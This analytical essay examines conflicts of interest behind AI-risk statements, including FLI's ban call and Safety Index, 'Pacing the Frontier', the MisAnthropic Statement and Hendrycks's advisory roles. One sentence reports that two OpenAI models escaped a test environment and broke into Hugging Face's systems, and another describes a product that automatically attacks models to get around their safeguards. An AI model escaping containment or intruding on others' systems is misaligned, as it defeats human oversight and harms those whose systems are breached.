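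MIRI approached people in government and national security as well as scientists and its own allies. Former officials were more willing to speak publicly than serving ones, who could embarrass their employers by doing so, so the refusals probably had more to do with the officials' jobs than with the book's argument. MIRI has not published a list of everyone it asked, and it would be hard to do so without exposing people who had spoken in confidence.

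In an essay that June, Soares concluded from this that others who worry about AI should state their fears plainly and without embarrassment, because listeners take their cue from the speaker. MIRI has an interest in that conclusion because it has staked its reputation on blunt language.

Some endorsers had already shown concern about AI risk. Max Tegmark and Bruce Schneier had both signed the CAIS statement two years earlier. Buterin, who also praised the book, had given MIRI cryptocurrency worth more than $4 million in 2021.

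### A ban, and a grade for those who might sign

In October 2025, FLI called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. FLI sought signatories well beyond the field, and the list included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Politicians could not easily treat the list as the work of one party, though most signatories had no special knowledge of AI.

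A company that wanted publicity would hardly ask for a ban on its main project, so this statement doesn't fit well with some sceptics' view that talk of superintelligence mainly helps companies exaggerate what their products can do. Tegmark told CBS News that plenty in AI is overhyped, but that progress had still been faster than most people predicted four years earlier.

The Future of Life Institute also grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, which records who has signed the statement. In its entries for eight companies, the institute counts six current staff members at Anthropic, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind, none of them in leadership. It found no signatures at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Peng Zhang of the Chinese company Z.ai was the only head of the eight companies to sign.

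This creates a conflict of interest for FLI, which wants companies to support its statement and also runs the index that publicly rates how responsible they are. A chief executive who spends heavily on safety but thinks a ban would be a mistake could reasonably complain that FLI is grading companies on whether they agree with it. The case for the indicator is that a signature is public, easy to check and difficult to fake once someone verifies it, and that a company's attitude to a ban on the most dangerous systems is relevant to its attitude to extinction risk.

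According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers assigned the grades in the July 2026 edition, using 37 indicators in six categories. The indicator has no fixed point value, so the effect of a signature depends on how much weight each reviewer gives it. Signatures cannot have been decisive in the previous edition, because xAI, where nobody had signed, came fourth, ahead of Z.ai.

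Outside reviewers protect against a conflict of interest only if they do not share it. Axios noted that FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members have similar concerns, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. All three had signed the CAIS statement, and Russell had also signed the call for a ban. They know the subject well, but companies that disagree with them may wonder whether anyone on the panel holds the opposing view.

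Tegmark defends the index as a way to change companies' behaviour. He told Axios that its survey was already affecting internal discussions, and that more than half the companies had answered it, after almost no interest at first. If that is the purpose, recording signatures makes sense, because it gives companies a reason to sign. But a signature given to improve a company's grade is weaker evidence of what its leaders believe.

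### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier*, the statement with the most signatures from inside the industry, appeared on 28 July 2026. In it, employees of AI companies warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but do not ask anyone to slow down now.

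*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) notes that two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight, gave the employees organisational support. Encode campaigns for AI regulation. Guidelight's co-founder Steven Adler is a former OpenAI safety researcher who called the race to build human-level AI a "very risky gamble" when he left the company (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Both groups therefore had a position to advance, though neither sells AI models.

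A GitHub user saved a plain-text copy of the list on the day of publication. It then had 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The table compares the count by employer with FLI's count for the superintelligence statement.

| Employer | Signed "Pacing the Frontier" | Share of the list | Signed FLI's call for a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 6 |
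| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 4 |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 5 (Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | 0 |
| Others | 18 | 2% | not comparable |

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, 1,054 people signed the 2026 statement and 15 signed the 2025 one. The difference in wording must explain much of the gap, but several other things had also changed. FLI invited anyone to sign the 2025 statement, while the 2026 organisers approached company staff. OpenAI had also just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Krueger guesses that many people signed out of a general unease with many causes.

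The organisers had collected most of the names before the public saw the text. More than 80% of the 1,386 signatures counted by November were there on the first day. Prominent people were still joining, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He wrote in a comment on a later version of *Pacing the Frontier* that a bad implementation could make things worse.

The page displays the best-known names first. A visitor initially sees 20 signatories, and the first seven all have "chief" in their titles. The list further down includes recruiters, sales staff and at least one outside consultant. They may be right about AI, but the description "employees of frontier AI companies" covers people with very different access to the evidence.

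Readers can look up the 867 named signatories, but for the other 267 they have only the employer's name and must trust that the organisers checked the rest. An OpenAI employee known online as "roon" said that he had signed with his real name, but that the organisers thought it would be "cooler" to show the pseudonym.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Trask divided slightly later signature counts by the number of staff on LinkedIn, which is a crude source for this. The list also gives "Google" as the employer of people who may work outside DeepMind. Some employees who did not sign may never have been asked. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, a far larger share of whom signed.

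Soares went through the carefully worded text clause by clause and called it decent by the standards of 2024 but still too soft. He disliked the opening promise of "a dramatically better future", and compared it to engineers who start by praising the commute when they introduce a bridge that might collapse. He thought the public could read "emerging risks" and think of today's security failures, while signatories think of the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it. He would have liked the statement to include the word "stop", but thought it would have lost many signatories.

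Signatories count equally towards the total, but the 70 comments they left on the first day show that the wording covered a wide range of views. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. His colleague Dylan Moore supported the statement but wanted the United States to keep its lead. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

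### Were the employees speaking against their interest?

Most employees of AI companies receive part of their pay in shares, and a slowdown could make those shares worth less. Each employee's expected loss from signing is tiny, though, even if the statement looks like testimony against their financial interest. If an engineer owns $2 million in shares, a slowdown would cut their value by a fifth, and one more signature makes a slowdown more likely by one chance in 100,000, then signing costs the engineer an expected $4.

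The reaction of managers and colleagues matters more. Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders signed, and the company officially endorsed the statement, as did OpenAI. An Anthropic employee took little career risk by signing, and may have felt some pressure to. If so, the pressure cannot have been overwhelming, since by Trask's figures about nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign.

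Meta had 62 signatories. On the day its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival companies for discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Meta employees who signed under their own names were publicly disagreeing with the head of their company, so each of their signatures is better evidence of conviction than one from Anthropic. Comments that went beyond the agreed text are also better evidence of conviction. Swante Scholz of Google, for example, worried in public that his own company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely.

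An earlier letter, which criticised the signatories' own employers, was riskier to sign. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic accused AI companies of using confidentiality agreements to silence them. Six of the 13 stayed anonymous, The Hill reported, compared with fewer than a quarter of the signatories in 2026, who had the blessing of two employers.

The Next Web also collected the main accusations of self-interest. Critics often suspect the large companies behind safety letters of seeking rules that would keep smaller rivals out. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said of the chief executives, "It is their company. They could just stop."

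The usual reply is that no company can stop alone without falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this view as a consensus among the people who build AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Suppose two companies each value the outcome at 1 if both race and at 3 if both slow down. Each values racing alone at 4 and slowing down alone at 0. If the rival slows down, racing yields 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, racing yields 1 instead of 0, so both race and end up with 1. Only an enforceable agreement will get them to 3, so a company could sincerely ask the government for help while continuing to race.

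This answers Sinofsky only if the numbers are roughly right. A company that expected its own next model to cause a disaster would do better to stop, regardless of what its rivals did. The argument also fits a cynical company as well as a worried one, because a company that mainly wanted protection from new competitors would request the same government programme. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but were concerned about how the technology was advancing. A clearer test would be whether the signatories supported a specific government limit that would hurt their own companies.

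Signatories who don't work for AI companies can also have something to gain. Pielemeier compares "Pacing the Frontier" with three other letters from autumn 2026. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, gathered more than 200 signatures for conditions under which outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Many signatories do such evaluations, so they would get better access and probably more work if companies accepted the conditions. Pielemeier also has a stake, which he discloses, because the organisation he directs helps run the project behind one of the four letters.

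He found that relatively few people had signed more than one of the four statements. Each organiser seems to have drawn mainly on its own circle, whether company staff, evaluators, think-tank contacts or human rights groups. People in a circle often share an employer, funder or profession, so a reader who knows the organiser can guess some of their interests even when the page omits them.

The pages list little about signatories beyond a job title. For each statement, the last column of the table below gives one relevant tie that a reader would have to find elsewhere.

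| Statement | Shows affiliation? | Shows pay or shares? | Shows funding? | A tie to look up elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI research letter, 2015 | Yes | No | No | Musk's gift to FLI and his advisory seat |
| FLI pause letter, March 2023 | Yes | No | No | Musk's newly registered AI company |
| CAIS sentence, May 2023 | Yes, sometimes only one of several | No | No | Tallinn's and Moskovitz's stakes in Anthropic |
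| Endorsements of MIRI's book, 2025 | Usually a current or former post | No | No | Buterin's donation to MIRI |
| FLI call for a ban, October 2025 | Yes | No | No | FLI's grading of companies whose staff might sign |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Yes, even for anonymous signatories | No | No | Employees' shares in their companies |

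## The November 2026 statement on Anthropic, and the groups said to have stayed silent

Most earlier statements concerned AI development in general, but on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of critics published one about Anthropic alone. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that the company itself considers dangerous, and of using a reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation led the effort, has said that other safety groups agreed but were afraid to sign.

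### The organiser and its three charges

A reader could easily miss who organised the statement, because its page names no organiser and attributes it to "a broad coalition of signatories". Both contact addresses on the page belong to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS describes itself as having "joined" the coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in CAIS's newsletter that CAIS had led the statement.

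The page listed 92 people on the first day. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 by the evening of 19 November, and CAIS reported more than 1,000 by 24 November. Most signatories therefore signed after the text was public, unlike those of "Pacing the Frontier". The share sale went ahead at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

*‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) lists the three charges CAIS made in its announcement. Anthropic does not seem to have answered the statement directly, but its representatives had already responded to similar criticism on all three points.

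CAIS accuses Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), makes the case in more detail. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic disclosed that Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code, and that the company might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that developers should pursue recursive self-improvement very carefully, if at all. Anthony Aguirre, who runs FLI, wants Anthropic to stop this work immediately and campaign for a law requiring its competitors to stop too.

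In October, Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the two groups that had supported "Pacing the Frontier", asked Amodei why anyone should trust Anthropic. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026), Amodei answered that Anthropic had always pursued a "race to the top", in which a company that builds the technology responsibly raises the standard for the others. The two sides mostly agree on what Anthropic is doing but disagree about whether a company can make a dangerous technology safer by being among the first to build it.

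The second charge is that Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. TBPN Digest's *anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) quotes a spokeswoman who told Time that the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The digest interprets the change as allowing Anthropic to release models it classifies as dangerous if competitors have already released comparably risky ones. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* covers the argument that a stricter developer could fall behind while doing little to reduce the overall risk. It also warns that looser commitments speed up development, which encourages further loosening.

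This charge is the easiest to check because anyone can compare the two versions of the policy. The signatories also say that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly". That is harder to defend for the February change, which the company announced and explained to a national magazine.

The third charge is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. CAIS was a party to this dispute, because its sister organisation had co-sponsored one of the bills, California's SB 1047. A newer example is a draft federal bill by Anthropic that leaked in October. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a defence by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published proposals as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wants in law.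 Mowshowitz replied that anyone who circulates a bill is showing what they are asking for, and that these terms were not good.

### What the list of names reveals

The form on the page has no questions about signatories' shares, funding or other interests, but some interests are easy to spot. Igor Babuschkin is listed as a co-founder of xAI and the head of a newer company, River AI. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models that compete with Anthropic's closed ones. George Hotz runs a company that sells computers for AI. Firms like these could gain customers, recruits or investors if Anthropic lost its reputation for safety.

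These interests make their signatures weaker evidence, but a co-founder of a frontier AI company is also unusually well placed to see how competition affects safety promises. The page has no information on whether Babuschkin still owns shares in xAI, which would help readers judge how much he had to gain.

Other entries are less informative. The list describes Geoffrey Irving as co-founder of an organisation called Resolution but omits his earlier posts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Hendrycks appears only as the head of CAIS, though he has also advised xAI. Mary Rasenberger appears as head of the Authors Guild, with no mention that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued it over pirated books. Some writers on the list may therefore hold a grudge against the company, although the settlement gives them no financial reason to sign.

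At least 16 of the first 92 signatories lead or work for groups that study or campaign on AI risk, including MIRI, FLI, ControlAI and three branches of the PauseAI movement. These signatories gain attention if the statement succeeds, and most had publicly committed to their positions long before signing. Because their signatures were predictable, those signatures should change a listener's mind only a little.

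About 20 others are mathematicians or philosophers, including the Fields medallists Peter Scholze, James Maynard and David Mumford. Most have no evident stake in how AI companies fare. They probably have no inside knowledge of Anthropic either, but much of the case rests on public documents. Philosophers also have some training relevant to judging the claim that Anthropic seeks power "in the name of the greater good". The group's support is reasonable evidence that the argument persuades intelligent people who gain nothing from it, but weak evidence about how Anthropic handles dangerous models.

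A signatory's listed affiliation may not reveal every relevant interest. Huw Price is listed as an emeritus professor of philosophy at Cambridge, but he also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk there with Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. If their friendship influenced Price at all, it probably made him more reluctant to sign, which gives readers more reason to take his signature seriously.

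The signatories' political variety is better evidence than their number. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants to build AI as fast as possible, while Joep Meindertsma founded one that wants to pause it. Hendrycks said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything", and it is hard to think of one donor or employer whom all of them would want to please. But people who disagree so widely may have signed because of different parts of the statement. An accelerationist can object to Anthropic's lobbying for regulation without worrying that AI will escape human control, so a thousand signatures under the whole text don't show that a thousand people agree with each charge.

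Nate Soares of MIRI, who signed the statement, published his own reasons the day after it, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). His complaint there is narrower than the statement's. He says he is not confident whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he is sure that a company that does this must do everything in its power to change the circumstances that seem to require it, and he thinks Anthropic has not.

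### The claim about private agreement

According to Hendrycks, some AI safety groups agreed with the statement in private but would not sign because they feared losing relationships or funding. He did not name the groups or describe any threat. He may have withheld the names to protect people who had confided in him, but without them nobody can check the claim or reply to it.

Hendrycks also has an interest in claiming that colleagues declined to sign out of fear. Their refusals would otherwise make him look isolated, but if they were afraid, he can count the refusals as hidden support. He may still be right. Some officials had praised MIRI's book only in private, and as the organiser he was well placed to hear why people refused.

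Nobody seems to have published an account of being asked to sign and declining, either from fear or from disagreement. This silence is to be expected whether or not the claim is true, because people rarely announce that they have declined to sign something, and a director who admitted to fearing a funder would offend the funder.

Some people may have declined to sign simply because they disagreed with the statement. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticised the company severely but stopped short of the statement's conclusion. Three weeks before the statement appeared, he wrote that Anthropic had taken bold stands at substantial cost and had a relatively strong but still inadequate safety culture. He thought a company could be the best available and still not be good enough. He also judged the leaked bill stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. Someone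 with these views might accept every fact in the statement but object to its portrayal of Anthropic as trying to seize power. Mowshowitz was not among the first 92 signatories, but it is unclear whether the organisers asked him to sign.

Other groups may have a policy against signing. Nobody on the first day's list gives METR, GovAI or MATS as an affiliation. METR publishes assessments of several AI companies, and readers would have reason to doubt its next assessment if its staff had just joined a campaign against one of those companies. METR also depends on Anthropic for access to models, so neutrality and self-interest would both lead it not to sign, and an outsider could not tell which had mattered more.

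Some of the groups may also have turned down a harsher text than the one the public read. FLI's announcement quotes a sentence in which the signatories say "we must curb Anthropic's political influence", but that sentence is missing from the published statement. FLI may have copied it from an earlier draft.

The number of signatures also doesn't show how many groups agreed with the statement but kept quiet. If the organisers approached 100 groups and 30 signed, it could be that 30 agreed and all of them signed, or that 60 agreed and half of them kept quiet.

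### How dependence could arise without a threat

A group may worry about losing funding even if its funder has made no threat. Suppose a group gets 60% of its $2 million yearly budget from one funder, and its director thinks there is a 5% chance that signing would cost the group that money. The expected loss is $60,000, and signing would add one name to a list that will have 1,000 names anyway. A director who fully agrees with the statement could decide that signing is not worth the risk, even if the funder would not have minded.

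Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who both invested in Anthropic, fund a large part of the world's AI safety research. Anthropic's co-founders and employees are another source of money. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, many early employees care about AI risk, and the company has matched employees' donations of shares. The flotation brought them closer to turning those shares into cash for charities. A safety group that hoped for some of this money had more reason to avoid a quarrel with Anthropic in November 2026 than ever before.

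Friendship can discourage criticism just as money can, and it is harder to trace. People who run foundations, safety groups and AI companies have often studied, worked or lived together. The director of a safety group may hesitate to call a company unsafe if the person who reads her grant applications used to share an office with the company's staff.

Former employees can face a more formal restriction. The forum summary *What could be more topical on the EAF* describes allegations that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement clauses into severance agreements, and dropped them only after the public criticised OpenAI for a similar practice. An Anthropic co-founder said in 2024 that the company would not enforce such clauses against people who raised safety concerns. Journalists and courts can examine a contract of this kind, but they have no comparable record of a director's worry about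 next year's grant.

### Grantmakers' ties to Anthropic

In 2025 the blogger Michael Dickens briefly reviewed several funders of AI safety work and reported financial conflicts of interest at Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Manifund, a platform for small grants. He found none at the Long-Term Future Fund. He also worried about friendships between senior staff at Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, which he thought might be a bigger problem than the financial conflicts. The public record supports most of his findings, with some complications.

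Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its main donor, Moskovitz, reportedly moved about $500 million of Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. This is close to divestment, because he can no longer profit from them. But a charity that holds Anthropic shares can give away more when their price rises, so the people who manage its money still have some reason to want the company to do well.

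The foundation has disclosed personal ties before. When it announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it said that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, advised the foundation on technical matters and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation. It also said that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky, who has left the foundation, joined the company in 2025. He no longer has formal power over the foundation's grants, but many of his former colleagues presumably still know him well.

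None of this proves that the foundation punishes criticism of Anthropic. One of the foundation's critics speculated in an online discussion that grantees could safely mix criticism of the company with praise, but that telling Anthropic it was harmful and should stop was slightly risky. The November statement did roughly the latter. The same critic thought the foundation had turned away many groups for other reasons, such as its main donor's politics and a fear of bad publicity. A group that stayed silent to please the foundation might therefore have worried about looking reckless, whichever company the statement attacked.

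Dickens was right that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, Tallinn, has a financial stake in Anthropic. But Tallinn has not behaved like an investor who wants critics to keep quiet. In 2023 he signed the pause letter, which called for a pause that would have stopped Anthropic from training its most powerful models. He also told the news site Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that Anthropic's work was also a form of proliferation.

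Some groups with ties to Tallinn signed the November statement. Tallinn co-founded FLI, whose chair, president and head of government affairs all signed. MIRI's president also signed, and MIRI had matched donations in 2025 with a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These cases show that a group can take money from an Anthropic investor and still attack the company, but they are not typical. FLI can risk offending other donors because of Vitalik Buterin's gift, and MIRI has a reputation for bluntness. A small group with one funder and no such reputation would find it harder to criticize Anthropic.

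The Long-Term Future Fund collects money from many donors, and Dickens saw no financial conflict there. But it has not been fully separate from the other funders, because Open Philanthropy agreed in 2023 to match donations to it. A researcher looking for a large funder with no connection to Anthropic's investors would have had few to choose from.

None of the three funders appears to have replied to Dickens's review or to Hendrycks's claim. The funders' records confirm the financial and personal ties, but do not show that any group stayed silent because of those ties.

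### Silence as a form of conflict

Most rules on conflicts of interest cover what people say and decide. A scientist who publishes a paper can add a note about her funding, but a group that declines to sign a letter publishes nothing it could attach a note to. Silence can also be the proper response to a conflict. A director who declines to comment on Anthropic because its investors fund her group may regard this as recusal, but outsiders can't distinguish it from self-censorship. She could make the difference clear by announcing in advance that her group does not take positions on companies whose shareholders fund it.

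If fear did keep groups silent, readers of the list would underestimate how many people in the field agree with the statement. But they cannot correct for this by assuming every silent group agreed.

CAIS could provide the most useful record, because it knows whom it approached, which draft each group saw, when the group replied and what reason it gave. A trusted outsider could compare these replies with the groups' funding sources and publish totals without names. If, among the groups that agreed in private, those funded by Anthropic shareholders signed much less often than the rest, Hendrycks's claim would be far more credible. If both signed equally often, funding would be a poor explanation for the silence, although friendships might still matter.

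A survey could test the claim without relying on CAIS. In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide staff at safety groups into two halves. One half sees four harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them. The other half sees the same four plus a fifth: "I have kept quiet about an AI company to protect my group's funding." If the average count is 1.8 in the first half and 2.1 in the second, about 30% of staff have kept quiet for that reason, and in most cases nobody can tell who they are. The method needs many participants, because even with 200 people in each half, the margin of error could be about 20 percentage points.

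Researchers could use grant records from the next few years to test whether the fear was justified, by comparing the funding of groups whose leaders signed with that of similar groups whose leaders did not. If Anthropic's investors and staff kept supporting the signatories as before, directors would have less reason to keep quiet about the company.

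## Dan Hendrycks's advisory posts and the dispute over California's SB 1047

Critics accused Dan Hendrycks of a conflict of interest in 2024, two years before he suggested that other groups were keeping quiet about Anthropic to protect their funding. He was campaigning for SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, while he owned part of Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI systems. Within days, he agreed to give up the stake. He has also tried other remedies: he has advised AI companies for nominal pay, turned down shares and eventually stopped advising AI companies altogether. His case isn't evidence of how common such conflicts are, because reporters examined his interests only after the bill had made him a target.

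### A dollar a year from xAI

In the spring of 2023, after reports that Elon Musk would found an AI company, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which Hendrycks runs, warned in its newsletter that a new competitor would probably leave all developers with less time for safety. As Time reported, Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior employee at the new company, xAI, to ask how it would approach safety. The exchange led xAI to appoint him as its safety adviser.

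Hendrycks told the magazine that he still thought competitive pressure was the largest risk factor. But he expected xAI to become a leading company because of Musk's resources, and he wanted to help make its systems as safe as possible. This argument is sound if xAI would have grown just as fast without him and he could change what it did. Musk could certainly have raised money without him, though a respected safety adviser may have helped xAI recruit researchers who worried about the risks.

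To avoid conflicts of interest, Hendrycks took a salary of $1 a year and no shares, so he would lose only that salary if he resigned. He later said that he had turned down $20 million of xAI equity. If he had accepted it, a law that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost him $2 million, and he would have had that in mind whenever a legislator asked for his opinion.

Even with token pay, the xAI post gave Hendrycks access to Musk, one of the world's richest men, and a chance to influence a frontier AI company. He would have lost both by falling out with Musk. The token pay also helped xAI. People are more likely to trust a safety adviser who isn't working for the money, so paying Hendrycks $1 made his endorsement more convincing than paying him $1 million would have.

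In November 2024 Hendrycks also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels the data that other companies use to train their models. He told the journalist Sharon Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, that he had no equity and that the post paid $12 a year, compared with $1 at xAI. She pointed out that Scale was gaining an adviser with connections throughout the industry and close ties to Musk, who was about to join the Trump administration.

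Scale and CAIS had already been collaborating on research for a year. In early 2025 they published Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for AI models, and Hendrycks wrote a paper on AI and national security with Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Apart from the $12, this joint work gives a person in his position reasons not to embarrass Scale.

| Organisation | Role | Yearly pay | Shares |
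|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Safety adviser from 2023 | $1 | None |
| Gray Swan, until July 2024 | Co-founder and chief strategy adviser | Not public | A stake of undisclosed size |
| Gray Swan, after July 2024 | Adviser | None | None |
| Scale AI | Adviser from 2024 | $12 | None |
| Meta | Adviser | Apparently not public | Apparently not public |

Hendrycks has been fairly open about his advisory role at xAI. The first lines of his biography on a contributor's page for a conference in Singapore, SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), state his salary and that he has no equity. That is more than readers learn about anyone on the lists of signatories described above.

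Holding so many posts can also create a conflict of commitment. In 2024 Hendrycks was running CAIS, advising xAI and Gray Swan, and campaigning for the bill. Outsiders cannot tell how many hours he worked for xAI, which paid him one dollar.

### The bill and the start-up

SB 1047 was a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest AI models, those that cost more than $100 million to train, to hire outside auditors and to write and follow a plan for preventing catastrophic harm. *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a supporter's account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the votes as 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

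The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of CAIS, was one of the bill's three co-sponsors. Nathan Calvin, who then worked for the fund and later joined Encode, said on a podcast that CAIS had set it up partly because legislators, including Wiener, were asking for help. US charities can do only limited lobbying, so CAIS needed a separate organisation for it. According to Calvin, the fund gave technical advice, but Wiener and his staff made the final decisions about the bill. Hendrycks defended the bill in a long online thread and testified for it before a legislative committee on 2 July 2024.

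Two weeks later, Gray Swan launched publicly with two products. Shade automatically attacks an AI model to find ways around its safeguards, and Cygnet is a language model built to resist such attacks. Hendrycks had co-founded the company with Carnegie Mellon researchers, including Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board that August. Because Gray Swan had kept a low profile until its launch, many legislators who heard Hendrycks testify probably did not know he owned part of it, unless he had told them privately.

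The online magazine Pirate Wires (2024) made the accusation within days of the launch. It argued that CAIS's lobbying arm had effectively written the bill, and that Hendrycks could profit from the market the bill would create. It also warned that Gray Swan would gain power over the whole industry if its tests became regulators' standard for judging whether a model was safe.

The founder of Pirate Wires, Mike Solana, was also an executive at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that had invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI opposed the bill. The article mentioned none of this. But its main facts about Hendrycks were easy to check, so the magazine's interests matter more for its interpretation of them. Pirate Wires did correct the first version of the article, which had wrongly said that a new state agency would designate the auditors. That error made the conflict look worse, because such an arrangement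 would have given a company with friends among the bill's drafters a clearer advantage.

Some opponents of SB 1047 had larger financial interests than Hendrycks did. The Astral Codex Ten account quotes a report about Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose Fortune article against the bill influenced members of Congress. She had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning hard against the bill. According to the report, neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who cited her disclosed this. Newsom named her as an adviser on AI policy on the day he vetoed the bill.

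### Would the bill have brought Gray Swan customers?

Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits would resemble those of an accounting firm such as PwC, with auditors checking whether a developer had done what it promised, not whether its tests were good enough. This was a fair description, since the bill asked auditors to check compliance with its requirements. Hendrycks also said that Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits and that he was not involved in any work of that kind.

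But a company can profit from a law without doing the audits. Pirate Wires pointed out that an auditor needs something to check, and that developers might buy tools like Shade to produce it. In a statement on 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) took no position on the bill and said it was not and would not be "an AI compliance auditing company". It added that it would not design products to satisfy the auditing requirements and that its business model did not depend on the bill. A developer that had to test its model for dangerous abilities could still have bought Shade to do so.

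The bill would have brought Gray Swan few customers, because only a handful of companies were training models that cost more than $100 million, and most of them had their own testers. Gray Swan wanted to sell to AI developers of every size, and it had already won a UK government contract worth about £129,000 that did not depend on the bill.

A few customers can still matter a lot to a new company. Suppose the law had covered ten developers and led three of them to each spend an extra $500,000 a year with Gray Swan. That would have added $1.5 million in yearly revenue, roughly nine times the value of the UK contract. If investors valued the company at ten times its yearly revenue and Hendrycks owned a tenth of it, his stake would have gained $1.5 million on paper. All of these figures are invented except the value of the contract, but they show how the bill could have substantially raised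 the value of his stake.

The Astral Codex Ten account offers some indirect evidence on costs. Prediction markets gave the bill about a one-in-three chance of becoming law on the day before the veto. When Newsom vetoed it, shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the overall market. Investors evidently did not think the bill would hurt large AI companies much, which suggests they did not expect enormous compliance costs. But an extra $1.5 million in costs would be too small to show up in Microsoft's share price, even though it could matter a great deal to a start-up.

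Nobody can check the prediction directly because the bill never took effect. California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025, but according to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. Gray Swan has survived without the market that critics said Hendrycks was trying to create, so it evidently did not need SB 1047, though it might have grown faster with it.

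The charge was therefore reasonable as a claim about a conflict of interest, but much weaker as a claim about his motive. Hendrycks had worried about dangerous AI for years, and someone with that worry might well both support a safety law and found a company that makes AI safer. He was also offered much more money elsewhere. On the invented figures above, with a one-in-three chance of the bill passing, the bill would have been worth an expected $500,000 to him, a small fraction of the xAI equity he says he declined.

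### What divestment changed

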